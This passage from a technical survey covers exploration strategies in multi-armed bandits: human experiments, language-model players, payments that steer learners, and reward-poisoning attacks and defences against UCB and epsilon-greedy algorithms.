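Psychologists distinguish directed exploration, choosing an option because less is known about it, from random exploration, choosing unpredictably. An index with an exploration bonus produces directed exploration. Thompson sampling produces a version of random exploration in which choices become more random as total uncertainty rises.

Gershman designed a second task to separate the two, and Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, repeated it with 31 people in a brain scanner. Each option was labelled "safe" or "risky", and the players knew what the labels meant. A safe option gave the same reward throughout a block of rounds, while a risky one gave rewards that varied around a fixed mean.

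If one option is safe and the other risky, an exploration bonus should make people favour the risky one even when their means are equal. If both options are risky, the bonuses roughly cancel out. Thompson sampling predicts no preference between options with equal means, but it predicts that people will respond less to a given difference in means when both options are risky than when both are safe.

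People did favour the risky option (p = 0.000005). They were also less sensitive to differences in means when both options were risky, but this effect was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). Tomov and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and note that earlier runs of the experiment found the same pattern.

A preference for risky options could also come from a liking for erratic rewards. The round-by-round analysis is better evidence of curiosity, because a liking for variance would not fade as people played a risky option more. For that analysis, Tomov and colleagues used the hybrid rule described earlier, with an extra term for the plain difference between the estimates:

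$$P(\text{option 1})=\Phi\!\left(w_1V+w_2\,\mathrm{RU}+w_3\,\frac{V}{\mathrm{TU}}\right),$$

where $V=Q_1-Q_2$ is the difference between the estimates, $\mathrm{RU}=\sigma_1-\sigma_2$ is the difference in uncertainty, and $\mathrm{TU}=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$ is the total uncertainty. The fitted weights were 0.166, 0.175 and 0.005, all clearly above zero. The full formula also fitted better than a bonus alone or Thompson sampling alone, and each of those fitted better than softmax.

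With these weights, the player who averaged 6 on the left and earned 5 on the right would choose each arm almost exactly half the time, because the left arm's higher estimate adds 0.21 to the sum in brackets and the right arm's greater uncertainty subtracts 0.21.

Without its third term, this formula would describe an index policy with noise. Each option's index would be its estimate plus about 1.05 standard deviations, and the noise would always have the same spread. The third term prevents an exact match, as it does in the simpler hybrid rule, but it contributes only 0.002 in the example. It becomes large when total uncertainty is close to zero, such as after someone has tried two safe options once each. So a noisy index describes these people well while they are unsure about the options, and less well once they know exactly what reward each one gives.

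People also consider how long they have left to use what they learn. Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, showed 60 people three apple trees, with zero, one or three sample apples from each, and let them pick either once or six times. Bigger apples were worth more. On the first of six picks, people chose less familiar trees, and trees with lower expected rewards, more often than when they had only one pick. The samples came from the same kinds of tree in both conditions, so an index would have to include the number of picks left, as well as the record, to explain the change.

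Dubois and colleagues also found signs of habits that take less computation. People seemed to give an extra bonus to any tree they knew nothing about, and they occasionally picked a tree whose only sample was visibly poor. Purely random choice, as in the ε-greedy rule, accounts for the second habit. An exploration bonus does not, because another tree with one sample was just as unfamiliar and looked better.

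### Whether a few running values are enough

The experiments above compare formulas that researchers wrote in advance. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) used neural networks to search over families of formulas. They analyzed 617,871 choices by 862 participants, who played 150-round games with four options whose average payouts drifted from round to round. They fitted each model to 80% of the participants and tested it on held-out participants. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

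| Model | What determines a chosen option's new value | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best RL | Its old value and latest reward, by a standard formula | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | Its old value and latest reward, by any formula a network can learn | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | The same, plus the current values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | The latest reward and a memory of earlier rewards from all options | 68.3% |
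| Vanilla RNN | No separate value; a general network uses the whole record | 68.3% |

Best RL is the recency-weighted average with two additions. An option's value drifts back towards a starting point while the option goes unused, and the option chosen last gets a bonus or penalty just for being chosen last. Both additions depend only on the option's own history and the time, so under the looser definition Best RL is an index policy with softmax noise. RL-ANN, which lets a network learn the update formula, is one as well. It improved the predictions by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the formula it learned was close to the standard one. This suggests that the standard formula is about as good as any when each option has only one running value for its rewards.

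The large improvements came from dropping the own-history condition. Memory-ANN still gives each option a value and favours the highest, but after a reward it calculates the option's new value from that reward and a memory of past rewards from all the options, instead of adjusting the old value. The same 60-point reward can therefore produce very different values, and a run of high or low rewards can affect the result for dozens of rounds. Identical rewards also produce lower values early in a game than later, which encourages people to explore first and settle on an option afterwards. Part of this memory also predicted how quickly people responded, although Eckstein and colleagues had fitted the model only to people's choices.

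Some of people's habits are the opposite of what a running average predicts. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of one half, an option that pays 80 points and then 60 ends with a value of 62.5, while one that pays 40 and then 60 ends with 52.5. A learner using this average is more likely to stay with the option after the falling sequence, but people were more likely to stay after the rising one, as if they expected the improvement to continue.

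That finding counts against running averages, but an index based only on an option's own reward history could reproduce it. For example, an index equal to the latest reward plus half the latest change would be 70 after the rising sequence and 50 after the falling one. A network with a rich memory of only each option's own rewards would show how much of the improvement depends on other options, but none of the five models in the table has that form.

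The way people search is harder to explain with independent noise in each round. They often tried all four options in four consecutive rounds, about twice as often as simulated RL-ANN players, and then stayed with one option for long stretches. Their runs of the same choice lasted 6.9 rounds on average, compared with 4.5 for RL-ANN.

A network with a memory can use the early rounds to adjust its predictions to each player, whereas Best RL uses the same six parameters for everybody. Some of the 7.7-point gap may therefore reflect differences between people. Eckstein and colleagues ruled this out as the whole explanation with further analyses, but they accept that it may contribute.

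### Language models as players

Language models vary a lot in how well they do on bandit problems, even when they are similar in size and age. In *TextBandit*, Lim, Damerla and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models only verbal feedback, such as "you earned a token", and did not let them reason before answering. Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2% of the time, while the larger Qwen3-8B chose it 37.5% of the time.

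Zhang and colleagues compared language models with people on Gershman's first task and on a harder one, in which 31 people had chosen among four arms whose rewards drifted over 300 rounds. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and three related models that write out their reasoning first: o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. On the two-armed task, reasoning raised directed exploration to roughly the human level. It also helped on the drifting task, but the models still directed their exploration less effectively than people did. Newer models have since replaced all six, so these results are weak evidence about the best current models.

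*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates collecting evidence from using it. In the study, 46 people and a wide range of language models played a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, and the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons out of use in each round, then names the biased one, and only that answer counts.

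The best strategy here turns out to be a strict index policy. A red is 1.8 times as likely from the biased button as from an ordinary one, and a green is a fifth as likely. So we can give each button the index

$$0.59\times\text{reds}-1.61\times\text{greens}\,,$$

where the weights are the logarithms of 1.8 and 5. The button with the highest index is always the one most likely to be biased. Guiomar and colleagues showed that pressing the likeliest available button each time, and then naming the likeliest one at the end, gives the highest possible success rate, 67.8%.

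People succeeded about 61% of the time, as did the best language models, such as GPT-5 mini. People lost 1.5 percentage points through their choice of buttons to press and 5.8 through their final answers, while models that reasoned at length lost an average of 5.1 and 2.9 points. People were therefore better at gathering evidence, and these models were better at drawing conclusions from it. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen.

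### Names and negative numbers

A formula that uses only rewards ignores an arm's label, even if the label is "Highest". Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested whether language models also ignore labels. Their games had three arms, which gave 75, 50 and 25 points every time. The labels were either random strings of characters or the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". These words were sometimes accurate, and sometimes "Highest" and "Lowest" were swapped. The table shows regret on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst.

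| Model | Random labels | Accurate labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |

UCB1, which doesn't use the labels, scores 0.15. With random labels, Gemini and Qwen performed about as well as UCB1 and explored in a similar way. With swapped labels, Qwen and OLMo mostly stayed with the worst arm. Gemini was not misled much by these labels, but in a version about recommending clothes, its regret was 0.56 with misleading product descriptions and 0.07 with helpful ones. Each condition had only ten games, but the differences for Qwen and OLMo are too large for that to explain them. Stronger models than these were available by late 2026.

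At least for Qwen and OLMo, such results rule out a single formula that turns an arm's rewards into an index regardless of the arm's name. The models could still be using an index, because even the strict definition lets each arm have its own formula.

Austin and colleagues also found that the models explored much more when all rewards were negative, and that labels then mattered less. They suggest that the models compare each reward with a scale learned from their training text. An index that starts every untried arm at zero would behave much the same way, because zero is a pessimistic starting value when rewards are positive and optimistic when they are negative.

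An index can account for both effects, but only if the observer knows what the model predicts from a name or a number before play begins. The record of rewards doesn't contain that information.

### Training a language model to explore

Training can teach a language model to play bandits well but also to give up on arms too early. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two models from 2024, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, on games with five arms. The prompt listed each arm's average reward and how often the model had tried it, which is most of what a UCB rule needs.

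In supervised training, the model learned from worked examples that calculated the UCB index of every arm and picked the highest. In reinforcement learning, it learned by trial and error from a reward. In one version, the reward was its winnings in the game. In another, it earned a reward whenever it chose the same arm as the UCB rule, but it wasn't shown how to calculate the index.

The next table gives results for the larger model over 64 games of 300 rounds. The last column counts the games in which a learner never chose the best arm from round 50 onwards.

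| Learner | Average reward | Best arm chosen | Best arm abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 games |
| After supervised training | 1.05 | 81.3% | 4 games |
| Trained on its winnings | 1.01 | 79.8% | 1 game |
| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 5 games |
| UCB rule | 1.04 | 80.6% | 2 games |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 71.7% | 16 games |

The model trained to match UCB slightly outperformed its teacher, but it also abandoned the best arm more often. Five games against two is a small difference. The better evidence for premature abandonment is the formula that the model came to write in its reasoning, which appeared 98% of the time:

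$$\hat\mu_a+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_a+1)}{n_a}}\,.$$

The teacher's formula uses $\ln t$, where $t$ is the round number, while the model's uses $\ln(n_a+1)$. With the teacher's value of $C=0.5$, the teacher's formula gives an arm with two plays a bonus that grows from 0.70 in round 50 to 0.84 in round 300, so the learner may eventually return to it. Under the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37 until the model plays the arm again. The language model replaced an index that depends on the round number with a strict one, under which lock-in is possible.

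A second model, trained on games with rewards of 0 or 1, learned a bonus of $C/\sqrt{n_a}$. This is the same fixed optimism that some customers have in Banihashem and colleagues' work, with $\eta=C^2$, and it leads to the same kind of failure.

Chen and colleagues trace the greediness to the training reward. Late in a game, UCB's bonuses are small and it usually picks the arm with the highest average. A model that always picks that arm will match its teacher most of the time without learning when the teacher would return to a neglected one. Training games also lasted only 50 rounds, so the model had little to lose by giving up exploration early.

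### Predicting choices and computing an index

There is a fairly strong case for using an index to forecast choices. Best RL used only six numbers and predicted 60.6% of the choices of people whose data were not used to fit it, compared with 68.3% for the most flexible network. For the Qwen model trained to match UCB, the formula in its written reasoning predicted its choices better than the UCB formula did. A forecaster can use such a formula without knowing how the learner works internally, as long as the new situation resembles the old one.

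Choices alone can't show that a learner computes the formula. In the game with four buttons, one player might keep a tally for each button, adding 0.59 for a red and subtracting 1.61 for a green. Another might use Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of all four buttons after every press. Only the first keeps a separate score for each button, but the two would make identical choices in every game if their arithmetic was exact and they broke ties the same way.

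The best evidence that the human brain computes the components of an index comes from measuring or disrupting brain activity. Tomov and colleagues looked at two areas that an earlier study had linked to uncertainty. Activity in the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, tracked the difference in uncertainty between the options and predicted changes in directed exploration. Activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex tracked total uncertainty and predicted changes in random exploration. The first result was not significant after correction in a search of the whole brain, so it depends on having chosen the area in advance. But Tomov and colleagues also cite an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex affected directed but not random exploration.

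Dubois and colleagues changed the random part of people's choices with propranolol, a drug that blocks certain noradrenaline receptors. Participants given propranolol picked the visibly poor tree less often than those given a placebo. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors had no such effect.

These findings suggest that uncertainty and randomness affect choices through partly separate processes, but they don't show that the brain gives each option a single score. Tomov and colleagues found that activity in the motor cortex reflected the combination of value and uncertainty in their formula. That combination compares two options, and the brain could make the comparison without computing a single score for either one.

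The trained Qwen models often wrote out an index for each arm, but this written reasoning is not always reliable evidence of how they chose. The model trained to match UCB frequently got the arithmetic wrong, and when it departed from its own formula, it chose the arm with the highest average more than 86% of the time. The supervised model trained on rewards of 0 and 1 followed UCB closely in games with those rewards, but that gave no warning of how it would play with negative rewards, which it had never seen in training. In those games, it miscalculated the indices and then often ignored its own results.

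To avoid relying on what the model writes, Guiomar and colleagues recorded the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, during the button game. In one game, the evidence first favoured button C and later button A. When the model reasoned at length, its internal state moved from the pattern associated with C to that for A a few rounds after the evidence changed. When it reasoned little, its internal state stayed near the pattern for C. Guiomar and colleagues had predicted both results from a formula fitted to the model's choices, but they describe the evidence as correlational, and the detailed comparison rests on a single game.

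Interventions on language models have so far been cruder. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) reports altering the internal units in Llama 3.1 70B that correlated most with uncertainty. Even small changes left the model unable to do its task. The units clearly matter, but such general damage doesn't show that they supply a bonus for unfamiliar options.

Even a network designed to imitate a known rule may match only its results. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, studied small networks that learn to name the best arm from a record of play. In theory, with unlimited training data and a large enough network, they should become Thompson samplers. In practice, their regret often stayed close to Thompson sampling's, but their choice probabilities failed two tests. One was to rearrange the record. In these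 games, a Thompson sampler's beliefs are the same whether an arm paid 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 1, but the networks' choice probabilities changed. The other was to let a network imagine future rounds using its own predictions. A consistent Bayesian can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction, yet the networks' average choice probabilities shifted. (An index that gives more weight to recent rewards would also fail the first test, so failing it is evidence against Thompson sampling and not against indices in general.)

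Some systems certainly use an index, because a programmer built it in. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, ask a language model several times what reward to expect from each arm. An ordinary program then adds the standard deviation of the answers to their average and picks the arm with the highest total. The system as a whole computes an index, but this doesn't show how the language model arrives at its predictions. In one version, the model estimates every arm's reward in the same reply, so one arm's score may depend on the others.

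A more convincing test for a language model that chooses by itself would be to find where it represents its uncertainty about one arm and raise that uncertainty slightly without changing the prompt. The model should then choose that arm more often and rank the other arms as before if it adds an exploration bonus to each arm separately.

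## Steering an index learner with payments and altered rewards

An index learner chooses the arm with the highest index, so its next choice depends only on the differences between the indices. If arm A has the highest index, 0.7, and arm B has 0.4, a steerer can make the learner choose B by raising B's index by slightly more than 0.3. Lowering A's index by the same amount works only if no third arm has a higher index than B.

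The steerer can offer a payment, which the learner adds to an arm's index for one round. Or the steerer can alter the reward that the learner records, which changes the index itself until later rewards dilute the change. If the target arm really is worse, the steerer has to keep paying every round, but altered rewards can keep the learner on that arm at a total cost that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

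### The smallest payment

Write $I_a$ for the index of arm $a$. The smallest payment that moves the learner to arm $a$ is

$$\pi_a=\max_b I_b-I_a .$$

A greedy learner's indices are average rewards, so the payment needed to steer it from an option averaging 0.7 to a target averaging 0.4 is the difference, 0.3. Liu and Ratliff (2025) use this formula in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* for a learner that picks the option with the highest average plus payment. The steerer must offer slightly more than 0.3 unless the learner breaks ties in favor of the target. The formula also assumes that the learner values a euro of payment as much as a euro of reward.

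When a learner uses an exploration bonus, the payment must also cover the difference in bonuses. In the earlier UCB1 example, arm A had averaged 0.6 over 20 plays and arm B 0.5 over 5. A greedy learner would stay on A without payment, but UCB1 chooses B because B's bonus is 0.57 larger and A's average is only 0.1 higher. Moving it to A therefore takes a payment of about 0.47. If the steerer keeps the learner on A and A's average stays the same, the required payment rises to 0.61 after ten more rounds and about 1.44 by round 1,000, because A's bonus shrinks while B's grows.

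Payments can also get a greedy learner out of lock-in. In the earlier example, a safe arm always gives 0.5 and a risky arm succeeds six times in ten, with ties going to the risky arm. Let $D$ be the risky arm's successes minus its failures after $n$ plays. Its average is $0.5+D/(2n)$, so when $D$ is negative the steerer must pay $-D/(2n)$ to get the learner to play it again. The payment is 0.5 after a failure on the first play, but only 0.05 if failures lead by two after 20 plays.

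Spitzer's identity, a standard result on random walks, implies that the expected total of these payments over an endless game is half the expected depth of the lowest point that $D$ ever reaches. The chance that $D$ ever falls to $-k$ is $(2/3)^k$. Summing these chances over $k \geq 1$ gives an expected depth of 2, so the steerer pays 1 in total, on average. Without the payments, lock-in would give the learner an expected regret of about 66 over 1,000 rounds.

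This costs so little because the risky arm is better and the learner's average eventually reflects that. If the arm succeeded only four times in ten, the payment would settle at about 0.1 per round and continue indefinitely. A steerer who doesn't know which arm is better needs a rule for deciding when to pay.

### Paying people to explore

An online shop faces this problem if its customers buy whatever has the best reviews and it wants some of them to try little-known products. In *Incentivizing exploration* (2014), Frazier and colleagues asked how much a steerer must pay such myopic people to get most of the reward that an ideal far-sighted player would earn. They discounted later rewards and payments by a factor $\gamma$ per round. A steerer who spends a share $b$ of the ideal total can guarantee a share $\rho$ of that total, whatever the arms, if

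$$\sqrt b+\sqrt{1-\rho}\;>\;\sqrt\gamma ,$$

and essentially not otherwise. With $\gamma=0.9$, paying nothing guarantees only 10% of the ideal reward. Payments worth 10% of the ideal total raise the guarantee to 60%, and payments worth 40% raise it to 90%.

An example shows where the middle figure comes from. A safe arm gives 4 per round, and there is an unlimited supply of untested arms. Each untested arm has one chance in a million of giving a million in every round, and otherwise gives nothing. Trying one is worth 1 on average to the person who tries it, so the steerer must pay that person 3 to give up the safe arm. It is worth another 9 to later people, after discounting. If everyone takes the safe arm, the discounted total is 40. If everyone explores until somebody finds a winner, the total is about 100, and the payments come to about 30. A steerer with a budget of 10 can pay for exploration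 in a third of the rounds, which brings the total to 60.

In each round of Frazier and colleagues' policies, the steerer lets the person choose freely with a fixed probability and otherwise pays them to make the choice an optimal policy would make. Han, Kempe and Qiang (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money*, note that this optimal choice can come from a Gittins index. In that case, the steerer uses the far-sighted Gittins index to choose the option to pay for and the person's greedy index to set the payment.

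Han and colleagues studied the case where people value money differently. Someone who values a euro of payment at only 50 cents of reward needs a payment of 0.6 to make up a gap of 0.3. If the steerer can't tell people apart, offering 0.3 fails with this person, while offering 0.6 overpays people who value money more. Better information about each person improves the guarantee. But if the steerer sees only the reward and not which arm produced it, no payment scheme can make people choose the optimal arms.

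Without discounting, both the regret and the total payments need grow only logarithmically. Wang and Huang (2018), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation*, analysed three algorithms that achieve this and found a lower bound on payments of order

$$\sum_a \frac{\Delta_a\ln T}{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu^*)}\,.$$

The formula multiplies the Lai–Robbins number of plays of each inferior arm by $\Delta_a$, how far that arm's mean falls below the best. A person who knows the arms well wants a payment of about $\Delta_a$ for each play. Ignoring constant factors, success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 give a total of $4.9\ln T$, or about 45 over 10,000 rounds.

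Sometimes people explore without being paid because their tastes differ. Each arm has some people who prefer it anyway, and others learn about it from their rewards. Chen, Frazier and Kempe's *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users* (2018) showed that if people's preferences fall into a limited number of types, the expected regret and payments can both stay below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. A steerer who controls what people see may not need money. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) surveys ways to encourage exploration through information about earlier people's experiences.

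### When the payment gets into the record

So far the learner has kept the payment separate from the reward, but a customer who got a discount may leave a better review than the product deserves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift*, cite industry studies that found this effect. In their model, a payment of $x$ raises the reported reward by at most $lx$, where $l$ is a constant, and later customers see only the inflated report.

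Suppose product A averages 0.7, while product B has a true mean of 0.4 and an average of 0.4 over ten reviews. The shop pays customers just enough to choose B, and each payment raises the review by its full amount, so $l=1$. The first paid customer receives 0.3 and on average reports 0.7. B's average rises to 0.427, and the next payment falls to 0.273. After a hundred such sales, B's average is about 0.55 and the payment about 0.15. In this average case B never catches up with A, because the payments that inflate its reviews shrink as the gap narrows.

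A lucky run of reviews, or a larger $l$, could still put B ahead. Customers would then buy B without being paid to and report honestly, which would bring its average back down.

Liu and colleagues turned this into a guarantee for a shop that chooses each target with UCB1. The shop pays only when the target has the highest index but not the highest average. The target's average can then trail the best one by no more than the target's own bonus, so the payment never exceeds that bonus. Averaged over all the target's reviews, the inflation is at most $2l$ times the current bonus, and both shrink as reviews accumulate. The main term in the limit on plays of an inferior arm rises from $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ to

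$$\frac{8(l+1)^2\ln T}{\Delta^2}\,,$$

which is four times as many if $l=1$. Regret and total payments remain logarithmic, and the same is true if the shop uses a suitable ε-greedy rule or Thompson sampling.

The guarantee applies to a shop that wants to find the best product. The same leak helps a seller who only wants to promote B, because it cuts what the seller pays for each further sale from 0.3 to 0.15.

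### When the steerer can't see the averages

Someone who can see the learner's records can easily calculate the smallest payment that will change its choice. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (Kannan, Kearns and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this access saves. A platform, such as a lending or holiday-letting site, pays its users never to favour a worse applicant over a better one. Each applicant is an arm, and users choose the one with the highest average reward so far. If the platform can see those averages, total payments over $T$ rounds grow roughly like $\sqrt T$. If it sees only whom the users chose, and there are three or more applicants, guaranteeing fairness in every round requires payments in proportion to $T$. A payment of 1 always works, because rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the platform can't be sure that any smaller payment will.

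In Kannan and colleagues' setting, the cost falls back to about $\sqrt T$ if the platform is allowed a fixed number of mistakes that doesn't grow with $T$. Liu and Ratliff's steerer also learns from offers that fail. In each round, the steerer offers a payment for one or more arms, and the learner picks the arm with the highest average plus payment. The steerer sees the choice and receives its own reward, but never sees the learner's reward. A shop is in this position when it offers discounts to customers who are still finding out what they like.

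The steerer must first work out which arm to pay for. In the long run, the best target is the arm with the highest sum of the learner's mean reward and the steerer's. Suppose the learner's means are 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B, while the steerer's are 0.2 when the learner plays A and 0.8 when it plays B. The sums are 0.9 for A and 1.2 for B, so B is the better target. Paying the learner 0.3 per play of B closes the gap between its two means and leaves the steerer with 0.5, compared with the 0.2 it would earn from A without paying.

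To find the smallest payment that gets the learner to choose an arm, the steerer repeatedly halves the range of possible payments. For arm B, the range starts as 0 to 1. The steerer offers 0.5, and the learner accepts. The learner then rejects 0.25 and accepts 0.375, so the smallest payment lies between those two. If the averages stayed fixed, ten offers would locate it to within a thousandth.

But the averages change, because each offer leads to another play. Suppose B has averaged 0.4 over ten plays when the learner accepts an offer of 0.31, and B then gives a reward of 0. B's average falls to 0.364, and the smallest payment that would work rises to 0.336, which is more than the offer the learner just accepted. To detect such changes, Liu and Ratliff's algorithm responds to each failed offer by repeating the lowest offer that previously succeeded. If that one fails too, the steerer stops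 searching and adds a margin large enough to cover the change in the averages. In a game of $T$ rounds, the search takes at most $2\lceil\log_2 T\rceil$ rounds, or 20 when $T = 1{,}000$.

The algorithm works in phases of increasing length. In each phase, the steerer searches for the payments again, uses them to collect more rewards from the promising arms, and then drops any arm that looks inferior. To decide which arms to drop, it needs to add its own average for each arm to the learner's and compare the sums, but it can't see the learner's averages. It therefore offers the learner a payment for each promising arm equal to 1 plus the steerer's own average for that arm. The learner adds its own average to each payment and picks the arm with the highest total, so the steerer can infer which sum is largest. The steerer gives the arm being tested a small advantage, which shrinks from phase to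 phase, and drops the arm if the learner still rejects it.

Unlike most elimination rules, this one keeps returning to the dropped arms. A payment has to make the target arm more attractive than the arm the learner currently values most, which may be one the steerer has dropped. If the learner has played that arm only a few times, a single reward can change its average a lot and make the steerer's estimate inaccurate. The steerer therefore pays for some plays of the dropped arms in every phase, and the number of these plays grows like the square root of the phase's length.

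With $K$ arms, the steerer's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\log(KT)}$, compared with a steerer who knows the best target and the smallest payment in every round. No algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{KT}$ on every problem, so the worst-case bound can improve by at most a factor of order $\sqrt{\log(KT)}$. Because this algorithm keeps playing bad arms, it can't achieve logarithmic regret on easier problems, and Liu and Ratliff leave open whether another algorithm could.

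They also study a learner that sometimes ignores the offers and explores, with probability at most $c_0\sqrt{\ln(2t)/t}$ in round $t$, where $c_0$ is a constant. With $c_0=1$, this limit is about 3% in round 10,000. A refusal may therefore mean either that the offer was too low or that the learner was exploring. The steerer repeats each search enough times that at least one is very likely to be free of exploration. It then tries the resulting payments from lowest to highest, moving to the next when one fails too often. To decide which arms to drop, the steerer repeats the test and uses the majority result.

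These precautions require larger margins and more plays of the dropped arms, which raises the regret to order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms. For a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. An earlier algorithm guaranteed regret of order $T^{11/12}$, or about 316,000, for a learner that knew its true means but sometimes explored. Liu and Ratliff reduced the order to $\sqrt T$ for that simpler learner. It is still an open question whether $T^{2/3}$ is necessary for a learner that goes by its own averages and explores.

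Every version assumes that the learner doesn't bargain. A busker who turns down the council's offers to get higher ones could mislead the council from the first day of its search.

### Lowering the rewards of other arms

A steerer who can alter rewards doesn't need to offer the learner anything. Suppose the true mean reward is 0.7 for arm A and 0.4 for the target, arm B. The steerer could add 0.4 to every reward from B so that its mean appears to be 0.8. The learner would then play B in nearly every round, and the additions would total about 400,000 over a million rounds.

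Lowering A's rewards is far cheaper, because the steerer acts only when the learner plays A, and the lower rewards make those plays rare. The table gives rough totals for a UCB1 learner over a million rounds, assuming each arm's recorded average equals its apparent mean. The learner stops returning to A once A's bonus no longer covers the apparent gap.

| Amount taken off each reward from A | A's apparent mean | Plays of A | Total taken off |
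|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 300 | 180 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 170 | 120 |
| 1.4 | −0.7 | 23 | 32 |

In each row, the number of plays and the total both grow in proportion to $\ln T$. Larger reductions make the total smaller because the learner comes back less often.

A greedy learner needs even less correction. If A has averaged 0.7 and B 0.4 over ten plays each, reporting a reward of zero for the next eight plays of A lowers its average to 0.389. The learner then switches to B, and A's average stays at 0.389 until the learner plays A again, so the steerer has deliberately caused lock-in. If B's average later fell below 0.389, the learner would return to A, so a careful steerer lowers A's average further than the switch requires.

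*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed that a steerer can do this without knowing any arm's mean. The steerer leaves the target's rewards alone and lowers the reward from any other arm just enough to keep that arm's recorded average below the target's, with a margin in case the target has a run of low rewards. Against an ε-greedy learner whose ε falls in proportion to $1/t$, the total reduction in rewards is of order $\ln T$, because the learner visits other arms only when it explores at random. The total is also logarithmic against a UCB learner.

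They tested the attack on two arms with normally distributed rewards. In the ε-greedy experiment, the better arm had a mean of 0.1 and the worse arm, which the steerer wanted the learner to play, had a mean of 0. Both had a standard deviation of 0.1. In 10,000 rounds, the learner played the worse arm 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. In ten million rounds, a UCB learner played the worse arm all but two times under attack and 156 times without it. Most of the reduction in the UCB learner's rewards came near the beginning, when the steerer made one large cut that kept the learner away from the better arm for a long time.

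### How low the cost can go

The UCB rule in these experiments uses the bonus $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/n}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the rewards. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, used it to work out how cheap an attack can be. Suppose the steerer wants the learner to play the better arm only $c$ times in $T$ rounds. After those plays, the arm's average must be below the target's by the whole bonus, $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln T/c}$. If the arm's true mean is $\Delta$ above the target's, the steerer has to remove about

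$$c\left(\Delta+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{c}}\right)=c\Delta+3\sigma\sqrt{c\ln T}$$

in total. Both terms grow with $c$, so it is cheapest to do everything on the first play. With $\Delta=\sigma=0.1$ and ten million rounds, the steerer removes about 1.3 in total for one play, and about 2.8 for four.

This calculation requires knowing $T$ in advance, and Jun and colleagues had already found the same reduction for that case. Zuo extended it to games of unknown length by enlarging the margin by 10% each time the learner returns to the arm. The number of returns grows only like $\log\log T$, and the total change to the rewards grows like $\sqrt{\log T}$, apart from smaller factors. Zuo also proved that every attack on this rule needs a total change of at least order $\sqrt{\log T}$. Misleading an ε-greedy learner takes at least order $\Delta\log T$, because the learner keeps returning to the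 better arm by chance, however bad that arm's record looks. Zuo concludes that UCB may be the easiest of the common algorithms to exploit.

That conclusion depends on the steerer being able to report any number, but a click is either 0 or 1, and no review can go below the lowest score. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, studied rewards that must stay between 0 and 1 after tampering. The steerer can then no longer keep a UCB learner away from an arm with one huge reduction. Whatever rewards it sees, the learner plays every arm at least about $\ln(t/2)$ times in $t$ rounds, once $t$ is large enough. Rangi and colleagues proved that tampering that totals less than order $\log T$ can't make this learner's regret grow in proportion to $T$.

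The steerer can succeed with an attack of order $\log T$ by reporting zero whenever the learner plays anything but the target (third row of the table). This works against any algorithm with logarithmic regret, as long as the target's mean is above zero, and the steerer doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses.

Some steerers can't alter the rewards but can change which arm produces them. A website's algorithm might choose one advertisement while an intruder displays another, so the algorithm records the second one's clicks under the first. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, showed that replacing every non-target choice with the arm that seems worst also keeps a UCB learner on the target, and that the number of replacements grows only logarithmically with time. The attack fails if the target is the worst arm, because the steerer has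 no worse arm to substitute.

### Learners that resist tampering

A learner given a limit $C$ on the total tampering can allow for the worst case. After $n$ plays of an arm, tampering can have moved its average by at most $C/n$. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) adds this amount to the usual confidence interval in an elimination rule, so the learner drops an arm only when tampering and bad luck together can't explain its poor record.

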